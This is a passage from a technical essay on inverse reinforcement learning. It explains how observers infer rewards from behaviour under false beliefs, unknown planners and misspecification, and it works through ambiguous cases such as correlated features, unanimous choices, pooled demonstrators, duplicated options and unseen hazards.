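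Wei and colleagues acknowledge that without their prior, one cannot tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs, and they claim only that the prior helps "to some extent". They mainly wanted policies that perform well with limited data, and found that assuming an accurate expert makes the learned policy more robust. That assumption is sensible for an expert who knows the environment, but our traveller doesn't know it.

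Information about her tastes helps more. Suppose her trips before the roadworks showed a weight of 1.39 on short. We give c a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the new taste a uniform prior on the share of short trips. The evidence favours a false belief over a new taste by about 2 to 1. The best versions of both models fit equally well, so this advantage comes entirely from their Occam factors. We still have to multiply this ratio by the prior odds that she would acquire such a belief.

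Under description length, stating c takes about 2.2 extra bits and saves none on these 20 trips, but it could be worthwhile if the observer also has to encode other trips. If she still takes short roads to other destinations, a general dislike of short routes no longer explains her behaviour. A dislike of this particular road does, but it takes as many numbers to state as a belief that the road is closed. We can distinguish the two by how she responds to information. If she sees a car come out of the road and starts using it again the next day, the change follows from a model of her beliefs, whereas a model based only on tastes needs another change of taste to explain it.

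*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) fits a demonstrator's whole internal model by maximum likelihood, assuming the demonstrator acts rationally on it. In a foraging task, the estimates closely matched the agent's actual parameters. The method can test for superstitions, such as a belief that two independent sources of food are correlated. But it can find only beliefs that its class of models includes, and it treats all behaviour as rational action on those beliefs.

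### An unknown planner

So far the traveller has been a softmax chooser with at most one false belief. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer if the planner may be any function p from rewards to policies. As before, they assume the observer knows the person's policy perfectly. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner maps that reward to π. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward. Watching the person in more environments can reduce some of the usual ambiguities of IRL, but it doesn't necessarily reduce this one. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

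They also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to an assistant that wants to help but does not know the person's reward. The result concerns regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest possible. This worst-case result does not show how likely such a reward is.

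The paper's main claim is that preferring simpler hypotheses does not solve this problem, although it usually weakens "no free lunch" results like this one. The reason is that some absurd, or degenerate, pairs of planner and reward have short descriptions. Of the two that came up under description length, one implies that our traveller wants nothing and takes the long road anyway, and the other that she wants to do exactly what she does. The paper adds a third pair, in which she always does what she hates. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

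Any compatible pair produces the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of these three pairs. If K is the length of the shortest program and c is now the length of the extra instructions, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c

Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. If we define −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R). The lengths of the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most the same constant c.

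Opposite rewards can also fit the same action in a more natural way. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to lose this hand to flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens.

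### The weakest steps

The argument about complexity requires a "c-reasonable" language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one where these conversions take at most c bits. This definition already contains much of the conclusion, but the requirement is hard to reject because, in ordinary programming languages, choosing the best action takes a short loop and reversing a reward takes a minus sign. The invented language in which the true pair has the code 0 would not meet the requirement, but nobody could design that language without already knowing the true pair.

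The word "comparable" is more doubtful. Armstrong and Mindermann call two lengths comparable if they differ by at most c, but a prior that halves with every extra bit turns a difference of 10 bits into odds of about 1,000 to 1. A small difference could therefore strongly favour the sensible pair, but it could just as well favour the reverse. A program that minimises costs is about as short as one that maximises rewards, and which is shorter depends on details of the language that have nothing to do with the person. If the two pairs are equally probable, their rewards cancel, and an assistant that maximises the average reward has no reason to prefer any action.

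Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable planner-reward pair has a longer description than the degenerate ones. If they are right, favouring the shortest description leads to the wrong answer; otherwise, it just does not separate the right answer from the degenerate ones.

One of their reasons for the conjecture is that a complete account of someone's biases contains a lot of numerical detail. In anchoring, for example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, change how much that person will pay for something. The effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a complete planner would have to include both effects. But the policy already contains these details, and they recognise that the important question is whether separating the planner from the reward requires more information. They argue that it does because judgements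 of rationality differ between cultures, between people and even within one person over time.

This argument depends on defining a reasonable pair as one that agrees with human judgement. Someone might object that a brain contains something like a planner and a reward, whatever people think about them. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then contain the same two parts, and describing them separately would take few extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related possibility, that reading Alice's algorithm could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and what she does when she expects to win. But we would need to know that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning represents it, which is difficult when the algorithm is in a human brain.

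Other measures of simplicity don't remove the degenerate pairs. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't penalise the zero reward, because its planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of either the planner or the reward doesn't help, because one part of each degenerate pair is already trivial. Requiring the two parts to have similar complexity would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses the zero reward in some states and rewards whatever the person does in others could still meet the requirement.

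### Normative assumptions and learned planners

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but people must already share some, since they often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. We might assume, for example, that the traveller's choices reveal her tastes better when she is well informed. Then, if she returns to the short road after seeing a car come out of it, we can attribute her 18 long trips to a mistake. Without that assumption, a sudden liking for the short road when she saw the car would explain her behaviour just as well.

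We also need such assumptions to recognise manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an assistant that can override a person's policy, as an extreme version of a manipulative advertisement. The resulting behaviour could mean that the person is still rational but has a new reward, or that their reward is unchanged and they have stopped acting on it. Only the second explanation implies that the assistant harmed them.

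Standard IRL avoids the theorem by fixing the planner in advance. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is an average over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

and an observer who assumes softmax choice gives one planner a probability of 1. A positive rationality coefficient also excludes the reversed planner. These are normative assumptions too, and behaviour may never contradict them. With the log-probability reward described earlier, softmax choice fits any policy that gives every action some probability, so a good fit does not show that the demonstrator is a softmax chooser.

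When we know of a particular bias, we can include it in the planner. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, do this for people's attitudes to gains and losses. One of the functions they consider, taken from prospect theory, values an outcome y relative to a reference point y₀:

v(y) = k₊ (y − y₀)^ζ₊ if y is above y₀, and −k₋ (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ otherwise

A commuter expects a 30-minute trip and can choose between a road that always takes 30 minutes and one that takes 25 or 35 with equal chance. If both exponents are 1 and losses count twice as much as gains, the second road is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 × 5 = −2.5, although it is equally fast on average. An observer who assumes that the commuter cares only about average time has to find some other reason why the commuter avoids it. Ratliff and Mazumdar demonstrated their method in a grid world and in a model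 of ride-sharing passengers based on a company's prices and travel times. However, the method only accounts for biases that the observer thought to include, and this formula does not include the false belief about roadworks.

Learning the planner from data would be more general. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) trains neural networks to act as planners and uses them to infer rewards in grid worlds. It compares these learned planners with networks trained to mimic an optimal or a softmax demonstrator. It scores each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting behaviour earns. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the 2019 project found significant practical difficulties with learning the planner.

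These methods also need assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one version that starts the network close to noisy rationality and then adapts it to the demonstrator, and another that learns the planner from examples with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns from known rewards, and accepts that behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward. Known rewards help because they would expose the traveller's false belief, as the prize for taking the short road did. But the observer must trust that the demonstrators really wanted the stated rewards, and that they plan the same way when pursuing their own goals.

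### Agents and devices

Another response is to compare explanations that involve goals with explanations that don't. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) computes the probability that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal, or a device, which only reacts to its inputs. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, for example, doesn't explain why its path is a parabola.

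The test system is a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device chooses its next move using only its previous move and what is directly in front of it. Agents and devices start with equal probability. Each score in the table is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the path, so lower is better.

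| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The roundabout path to a balloon still favours an agent by about 100,000 to 1, because a device would be unlikely to get there at all. The result depends on which mistakes and changes of goal the model allows. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When agents had to keep a single goal, the turn looked like incompetence, and the score was 92.1 for an agent and 64.5 for a device (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues let agents occasionally change goals, the agent's score fell to 30.3.

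This gives the zero-reward explanation a fair test, since a device is essentially a planner that ignores rewards. The test works in the grid because both classes are narrow. If devices can be any program, one of them can contain an interpreter that runs agents, so the agent explanation can never be shorter than the best device explanation by more than the interpreter's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting computing time, which makes devices that imitate agents less probable. But everything may then look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning isn't counted, so they suggest an additional penalty for complex goals.

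The comparison also doesn't solve the problem of the reversed planner. Suppose we apply the same model to the mistaken traveller, whose goal could be to take the short road or the long road. She made 2 mistakes in 20 trips if she wants the long road, and 18 if she wants the short road. When we average over ε, her record has the same probability under both goals, 1 in 3,990, because the average includes travellers who nearly always do the opposite of what they want. A simple device that takes the long road with some fixed, unknown probability would also produce her record with that probability. We could favour the long-road goal by requiring ε to be less than one half, but this would be a normative assumption, and it would give the wrong answer in her case.

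Later measures of goal-directedness have a similar symmetry. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores behaviour by how much better than chance a maximum-entropy policy for a given utility function predicts it. The score uses whichever rationality coefficient predicts best, so the scale of the utility function doesn't matter. A mouse that always runs towards a piece of cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the second score negative by checking whether the mouse does worse than chance.

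*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares the probability of getting a policy by optimising a randomly chosen reward with the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. In small random environments, the policies that seemed more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and reached more other states. The comparison helps to show whether there is a goal, but an observer still needs a planner to work out what the goal is.

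### When the assumed planner is wrong

Any planner simple enough to use will be somewhat wrong, so we need to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition. Let f be the assumed mapping from rewards to policies and g the true one. With unlimited data, an observer finds a reward R_H satisfying f(R_H) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. The assumed model is robust to the error if R_H is always equivalent to R*.

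They consider two kinds of equivalence. Rewards may have the same optimal policies, or, more strictly, they may rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping, by multiplication with a positive number, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Provided that f itself would identify the reward up to this equivalence, it is robust to g exactly when

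g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

for some transformation t that always produces an equivalent reward. In other words, the real demonstrator must behave just as the assumed one would with an equivalent reward.

A wrong rationality coefficient passes this test because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, but the traveller's false belief does not. If she believes the chance of closure is c = 2/3, she behaves like a well-informed traveller whose weight on short is −2.20 instead of +1.41, which reverses the ranking of the routes. The wrong model fits her trips perfectly, so the observer cannot detect the error from them.

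Other errors do less harm. Suppose we use Ramachandran and Amir's softmax model, and the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other in every state, but makes mistakes that don't follow the softmax pattern. The inferred values will still rank the best action first, so we will infer the correct optimal policy, even if the strengths of the preferences are wrong. Inferring the correct policy depends mostly on whether the demonstrator's most common action is the best one, which is not true of the traveller.

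In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A wrong discount factor shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, the driver scores the two legs by the bridge at −4 and −2 and the two by the tunnel at −3 and −5, with no discounting. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and considers a shaped reward with a potential of 1,000 at the bridge. The bridge legs then score +986 and −1,002. Under the assumed discount factor, this reward predicts exactly the same trips as the original one. Without discounting, it gives the bridge route a total of −16, against −8 for the tunnel, so it reverses the driver's preference. A larger potential would make the error larger, and no record of these trips would be evidence against the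 resulting reward.

This example depends on choosing an extreme reward, which a prior centred on zero would make improbable. But experiments suggest the problem also occurs in practice. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite work by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models of human behaviour from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who studied observers that are wrong about which options the demonstrator is choosing from, and found the consequences sometimes catastrophic. The traveller is an example if she is certain the short road is closed, because the observer then thinks she has two options when she sees only one.

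## Ambiguous cases in which the principles recommend different rewards

An observer who assumes the right planner may still have to choose among rewards, as with the weak preference for quiet after 20 trips. In the next six cases, the demonstrator chooses by softmax with a rationality coefficient of 1, the observer knows the transitions, and the baseline is even unless stated otherwise. Any disagreement between the principles therefore comes from the rule for choosing a reward, or from something the observer added to make the rule give an answer.

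### Quiet streets that are always shaded

In one traveller's neighbourhood, every quiet street has trees and every loud street is bare. She takes a quiet, shaded street on 88 of 100 trips. Under maximum entropy, the weights on quiet and shade must add up to ln(88/12), or about 2, but the split between them is undetermined because her choices depend only on the sum. Minimum relative entropy also determines only the sum, but the sum changes with the baseline. If people without preferences would take quiet, shaded streets four times out of five, the sum is 2 − ln 4, or about 0.61.

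A program that fits the weights will still report two numbers. With a small penalty on the squared weights, it reports 1 and 1, the pair with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit equally well. Gradient ascent from zero reaches the same pair without any penalty, because every step raises both weights equally. An L1 penalty does not determine the split, since 1 + 1 and 2 + 0 have the same absolute sum. The even split depends on the units used for each feature. If the map records shade as 2 for trees on both sides of the street and 0 for none, the squared penalty gives 0.4 to quiet and 0.8 to each unit of shade, so shade accounts for four fifths of the total reward.

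The shortest description names only one of the features and gives it the whole 2. If "quiet" and "shade" have equally long code words, the choice between them is arbitrary.

A Bayesian observer can assign some probability to every way of splitting the total weight of 2 between quiet and shade. If the two weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then once we know their sum, the weight on quiet has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The weight on shade is 2 minus the weight on quiet.

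Now suppose the city fells the trees on one quiet street, and the traveller has to choose between that street and a loud one that is also bare:

| Rule | Weight on quiet | Weight on shade | Predicted share of the quiet street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Code that names quiet | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Code that names shade | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Posterior | 1 ± 0.71 | 1 ± 0.71 | 71% |

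If ten such trips split evenly, they favour "shade" over "quiet" by about 77 to 1. The squared penalty and the posterior predict almost the same result for this test, but they have different implications before anyone runs it. Suppose an app must choose for her between a quiet, bare street and a loud, shaded one. The squared penalty gives weights of 1 and 1, so the streets tie and asking her seems to gain nothing. Under the posterior, the difference in reward between the streets has a standard deviation of 1.41, so one street is probably better, and asking her first would gain 0.56 on average.

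Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tried something similar in *Inverse Reward Design*, with a robot in a grid world. They treat the reward that a designer wrote for a training environment as evidence of what the designer wanted. Two sensors agree during training, and the written reward relies on one of them. In the test environment, one sensor reads some cells as the target and the other reads them as grass. In their illustration, a robot that takes the reward literally drives to those cells, while a robot with a posterior over rewards goes to the target on which both sensors agree. The posterior alone would not have steered the second robot away from the ambiguous cells; it also needed a planning rule that avoids cells whose reward is uncertain.

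### Twenty short trips out of twenty

When every trip is short, maximum entropy and minimum relative entropy with an even baseline both give shortness an infinite weight. Getting a finite weight requires a further assumption. We can match the average only to within 0.1, put a uniform prior on the share of short trips, or use the code that allows shares of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. We can also replace the weight with a prohibition, as Scobee and Sastry do.

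The assumptions matter more when circumstances change. Suppose the short routes acquire a toll, and we know from the traveller's other choices that it lowers their value by 3:

| Rule | Weight on short | Next trip is short | Next trip is short, with the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Infinite | 100% | 100% |
| Matching to within 0.1 | 2.20 | 90% | 31% |
| Uniform prior on the share | 3.04 (most probable) | 95% | 60% |
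| Code with three shares | 1.61 | 83% | 20% |
| "Never long" | None | 100% | 100% |

The 95 per cent figure is 21/22, from Laplace's rule of succession. The predictions for an ordinary morning are fairly close, but with the toll they range from 20 to 100 per cent. We can infer from the 20 trips that the weight is large, but they put almost no upper limit on it, because the traveller was never near indifference. To measure it, we would have to raise the toll until she started to waver, which would never happen if she follows a fixed rule against long routes.

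A baseline can reduce the inferred weight to zero. If people without preferences take short routes 95 per cent of the time, their behaviour is already within 0.1 of the record, so minimum relative entropy with that tolerance infers no preference for short routes.

Brown and Niekum avoid infinite weights by requiring the absolute weights to add up to 1, but the same problem then arises for the rationality coefficient. They set it to 100 for perfect demonstrations. They also used 200 random grid worlds to test demonstrators who took a random action 20 per cent of the time. With coefficients above 1 and up to 10, their bounds on how badly the learned policy might do were nearly always valid. With a coefficient of 50, the method treated the mistakes as deliberate, and the bounds were often too low.

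Twenty short trips in a row are weak evidence for a coefficient of 100, because a traveller who takes a long route one morning in 20 still has a 36 per cent chance of making them.

### A goal and a habit that lead to the same place

A robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a room with a charger, and the right door leads to an empty room. The robot chooses a door and then crosses the room behind it. It chooses the left door 88 per cent of the time. A reward of 2 for reaching the charger explains this, and so does a reward of 2 for choosing the left door with nothing for the charger. Potential-based shaping turns the first reward into the second, using a potential of 2 in the charger room and 0 elsewhere.

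The two rewards predict the same behaviour, so they have the same likelihood and the same entropy. The features we supply determine which one maximum entropy returns. "Chose the left door" and "reached the charger" always coincide, as quiet and shade did, so if we supply both, a squared penalty gives each a weight of 1.

Then builders swap the corridors, so that the left door leads to the empty room. The robot should now choose the right door 88 per cent of the time if it has the goal reward, but still choose the left door 88 per cent of the time if it has the door reward. The squared penalty predicts an even split, since each door now earns 1. The posterior with equal normal priors also predicts an even split, but both extremes remain possible under it.

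Under minimum relative entropy, the inferred reward is zero if the baseline already chooses the left door 88 per cent of the time, perhaps because that door is wider. The prediction after the swap is then the same as with the door reward.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains this kind of failure in general terms. When a shaped reward is stored as a table of states and actions, each entry includes the potential of the state that the action led to at the time. If the action later leads to a different state, the entry is out of date. A reward stored as "2 for entering the charger room" would still have worked after the swap, because shaping that depends on the actual next state works under any transitions.

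But even that version depends on the discount factor, as the driver's shaped reward did. If the robot comes to value a reward half as much for each step of delay, the goal reward predicts that it will choose the charger's door 73 per cent of the time, while the reward for entering the room still predicts 88 per cent. Skalse and Abate prove that some rewards that fit behaviour equally well under one discount factor are as far apart under any other as the paper's measure of distance allows.

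We can often use description length to choose between a goal and its shaped versions. In a grid of 81 cells, naming one goal cell takes 6.3 bits, plus a few for its reward. A shaped version with an arbitrary potential in each of the other 80 cells needs 80 more numbers, or 320 bits at 4 bits each. But in the hall with two doors, both rewards name one event and one number, so they are equally short. Even in the grid, a simple potential such as "closeness to the goal" may take only a few bits. Choosing the shortest description therefore rules out shaped rewards with arbitrary potentials, but it may not rule out those with simple potentials, which are the ones a person might really have.

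Demonstrations in both layouts would determine both weights. The log-odds of the left door are the sum of the door and charger weights before the swap, and the door weight minus the charger weight after it. Skalse and colleagues note that earlier researchers had also found less ambiguity when they combined behaviour from several tasks.

### One goes to the café, the other to the library

Two people make 10 trips each, one always to a café and the other always to a library. If we pool the trips, half of them end at the café, and maximum entropy gives a weight of zero. This weight fits the pooled average but wrongly implies that each person is indifferent between the café and the library.

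We can instead apply maximum entropy with one constraint for each person. Exact matching makes both weights infinite, with opposite signs, while a tolerance of 0.1 makes them +2.20 and −2.20. Minimum relative entropy with an even baseline gives the same weights. If the first person moves to a street where the trip to the café lowers the reward by 1 more than the trip to the library does, the pooled reward predicts the café on 27 per cent of trips, and the reward inferred for that person alone predicts it on 77 per cent. The entropy principle does not require us to separate the two people, and the pooled constraint allows a higher entropy.

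Description length does give a reason to separate them. Encoding the trips with one shared reward takes 20 bits, one for each trip, while encoding them with two rewards from the three-share code takes 8.4 bits. Bayesian evidence also favours separation. With equal prior odds and a uniform prior on each reward's share of café trips, two rewards are about 32,000 times as probable as one shared reward.

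All this assumes that we know who made each trip. If we don't, a code with two rewards needs a label for each trip to show which reward applies, and that label takes 1 bit, as much as the reward saves. Two people with firm and opposite tastes then look exactly like one person with no preference. Longer demonstrations help because a single label can cover many choices. If an outing involves five choices between two options and all five follow the same taste, the label still takes 1 bit but saves nearly 5.

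Without names we also don't know how many rewards to look for. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an early method for grouping demonstrations by reward required the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim removed this requirement in 2012 with a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings with any number of groups. Under this prior, a demonstration joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to the concentration parameter α. The method is called nonparametric because it does not fix the number of rewards.

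Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, tested almost exactly this case. They generated 10 trajectories of 20 steps from each of two simulated experts in a 10 by 10 grid. One expert liked red objects and avoided blue ones, and the other had the opposite tastes. After 500 rounds of sampling with α = 5, their method sorted all 20 trajectories correctly. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL scored zero on sorting, but only because it fits a single reward and so puts every trajectory in one group.

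The success was fragile. After 300 rounds with the same α, the method still had three groups, and many trajectories were in the wrong group. With a third expert, it found the right number of groups but sorted the trajectories poorly because two of the experts behaved too similarly. None of the values of α that Katupilla and Lakshminath tried improved the sorting.

They also describe the two recovered rewards as correct, which their figures hardly support. They scale the true and recovered weights to length 1 and report an average distance of 1.355 between the two, whereas weights in unrelated directions would be about 1.41 apart. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the trajectories could not show how either expert valued them. The experiment is good evidence that a Dirichlet process can separate two demonstrators, but not that it can recover what each one wants.

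Gleave and Habryka tested how pooling demonstrations from different tasks affects the inferred reward. In their grid of gold and silver cells, one task rewarded only gold, one only silver and one both. A single reward fitted to all the demonstrations worked well in the task that rewarded both metals, but in the other two it never led to a positive total, even in the best of five runs.

Entropy methods can also sort demonstrations into groups. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) combines maximum entropy with a Dirichlet process, and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fits a mixture of maximum entropy models whose rewards are neural networks. In both, maximum entropy is used to model behaviour within each group, but it does not determine the number of groups.

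### One road under two names

A traveller uses a hill road and a river road equally often, 10 times each. With two options and equal shares, the weight on the river road is zero. But suppose the map lists the hill road twice, under an old name and a new one, and the log uses each name for five of the trips. There are now three options, and an indifferent softmax chooser would take the river road only a third of the time. To match the observed half, the weight w on the river road must satisfy

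e^w / (e^w + 2) = 1/2

so w = ln 2, or 0.69.

As with the two sides of the park, minimum relative entropy avoids this if the baseline treats the two names as one road. But whoever wrote the baseline had to know that both names refer to the same road.

The other two principles lead to the same error, but only after more trips. Listing 20 trips among three equally likely options takes 31.7 bits. With a weight on the river road, the trips take 30 bits and the weight takes 2.2, so the shorter description leaves the weight out and predicts the river road on one trip in three, although the traveller took it on half. From about 29 trips onwards, the description with the weight is shorter. With a uniform prior on the river road's share, the Bayesian evidence from 20 trips favours leaving the weight out by 1.1 to 1, and more trips reverse this too.

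The error doesn't show until someone corrects the map. A weight of ln 2 then predicts that the traveller will take the river road two thirds of the time. If she still takes it half the time, she was treating the two names as one option. If the names had belonged to two real roads and one of them had closed, the predicted rise to two thirds would have been correct.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) traces the problem to the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the relative probability of two actions not depend on which other actions are available. Together with a few other axioms, it leads to softmax choice and the soft Bellman equation, so no change to the rationality coefficient removes the problem. In one example, a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, 10 of which are paraphrases of one another, and softmax choice gives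 the paraphrases about 91 per cent of the probability.

A standard remedy is the nested logit model, which McFadden introduced in 1978. It groups similar options into nests and applies softmax choice once between nests and once within them, with a different coefficient each time. If the coefficient within the nest is ten times the one between nests, the weight on the river road falls from 0.69 to 0.07. Somebody still has to decide which options belong together. Pitis suggests testing this by adding or removing an option and seeing whether the relative probability of two others changes.

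*Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2000) offers a more general answer. In its example, an outcome may be 1, 2 or 3. With no other information, maximum entropy gives 1 a probability of 1/3. Someone who can't tell 2 from 3 sees only two possible outcomes, so maximum entropy gives 1 a probability of 1/2. Grünwald interprets maximum entropy as the safest way to bet repeatedly in a lottery with one ticket for each outcome, all paying the same. Listing an outcome twice adds a second ticket for it, which changes the lottery and therefore the best bets.

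If there is a natural way to count the outcomes, as with the six faces of a die, he recommends using it. Otherwise, he suggests starting with equal probabilities for the values that the observed features can take, and using maximum entropy only for predictions that those values determine. Here the observed feature, whether the traveller took the river road, has two values, so each starts at 1/2, and the weight is zero however many names the hill road has. We should not use the result to predict which of the two names will appear in the log, because any answer would be arbitrary.

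Grünwald's rule prevents duplicate options from changing the inferred reward, but it makes the choice of features more important. If someone adds a feature for the old name, the features can take three combinations of values, so the starting probabilities become a third each and the weight on the river road is ln 2 again.

### A flood that never happened

Our last traveller has made all her trips in dry weather and puts a weight of 1.39 on short routes. Now the short route is flooded and the long one is dry. What should we assume about her attitude to flooded streets?

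Her record contains no evidence about the weight on flooded streets. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for fixed transitions and a fixed distribution of starting points, that behaviour determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping and changes to the reward in situations the demonstrator never reaches. A softmax chooser eventually tries every available action, so the only situations she never reaches are those that could not occur. If flooded streets had been available and she had never taken one, a large negative weight would fit best, as in the case of the 20 short trips.

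Maximum entropy allows any weight on flooding, because every weight satisfies the constraint. A penalty on the weights sets it to zero, as does starting a gradient search from zero, and the shortest description leaves flooding out. All three predict that she will take the short route 80 per cent of the time when it is flooded, the same as when it is dry.

A baseline can account for a hazard that the inferred reward omits. Suppose commuters in general would take a flooded short route only 5 per cent of the time. The traveller's taste for short routes multiplies the odds by 4, so minimum relative entropy predicts that she will take it 17 per cent of the time. The inferred reward still has no term for flooding, so a planner who maximised that reward alone would take the flooded route.

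For a Bayesian observer, the posterior on the flooding weight is the same as the prior. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted share of the flooded route is 76 per cent, only slightly below 80. The average reward for flooding is still zero, so an app that maximises her average reward will also send her through the flood. To avoid it, the app needs either a prior under which unfamiliar things are probably bad or a cautious decision rule. The posterior makes such a rule possible, but someone has to choose how cautious it is. If the app scores each route by the 5th percentile of its reward, the flooded route scores −0.26 and the dry one 0, so the app chooses the dry one. At the 10th percentile, the flooded route scores +0.11, and the app chooses the flood.

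In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target, but the robot then meets lava, which was absent from training. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the posterior leaves that weight uncertain. One of their methods for computing the posterior treats the written reward as a set of imaginary demonstrations and applies maximum entropy IRL to them. This method, combined with cautious planning, kept the robot out of the lava even when the designer had given it no feature for recognising lava. They report that it did substantially better than taking the written reward literally.

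*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies caution earlier, when choosing the weights. It treats the rewards of rarely visited features as more uncertain and selects one set of weights that makes the robot avoid terrain with those features. The robot therefore doesn't have to plan with many rewards at once, but it will also avoid unfamiliar terrain that is harmless, such as a newly paved path.

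Brown and Niekum show how much it matters whether the demonstrator could have met the hazard. They gave their method one demonstration of a driver who changed lanes at random on a busy highway and never hit a car. They compared three policies: one that drove safely but preferred the right lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based only on average features ranked the safe policy last, because its use of the lanes differed most from the demonstration. The posterior, with a uniform prior on the weights, ranked all three correctly. Average features omit the evidence that the driver could have hit a car at many points and avoided it each time.

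We would therefore learn more about the traveller's attitude from a single morning with a flooded street on the map than from any number of dry ones. Asking the traveller would also work. Gleave and Toyer point out that having people compare options avoids this ambiguity, though it takes those people more effort.

In the table, a tolerance is always 0.1 and a penalty is on the squared weights.

| Case | Maximum entropy | Minimum relative entropy | Bayesian posterior | Description length | What would decide |
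|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet is always shaded | Weights sum to 2; 1 each with a penalty | Same; a different sum if the baseline is uneven | 1 each on average, but any split possible | 2 on one feature, 0 on the other | A quiet street without shade |
| All 20 trips are short | Infinite; 2.20 with a tolerance | Same; 0 if the baseline is 95% short | 21/22 for the next trip | 1.61, or "never long" | A toll on short routes |
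| Charger or left door | No choice; 1 each with a penalty | Same; 0 if the baseline prefers the left door | Keeps both | Usually the goal; here a tie | Swapping the corridors |
| Café and library | 0 if pooled; ±2.20 for each person with a tolerance | Same | Two rewards | Two rewards | Knowing who made each trip |
| One road under two names | ln 2 | 0 if the baseline counts roads, not names | Slightly favours 0, then ln 2 with more trips | 0, then ln 2 from about 29 trips | Correcting the map |
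| Flooding never seen | Any weight; 0 with a penalty | Same, with any caution coming from the baseline | Same as the prior | 0 | A flooded street among the options |
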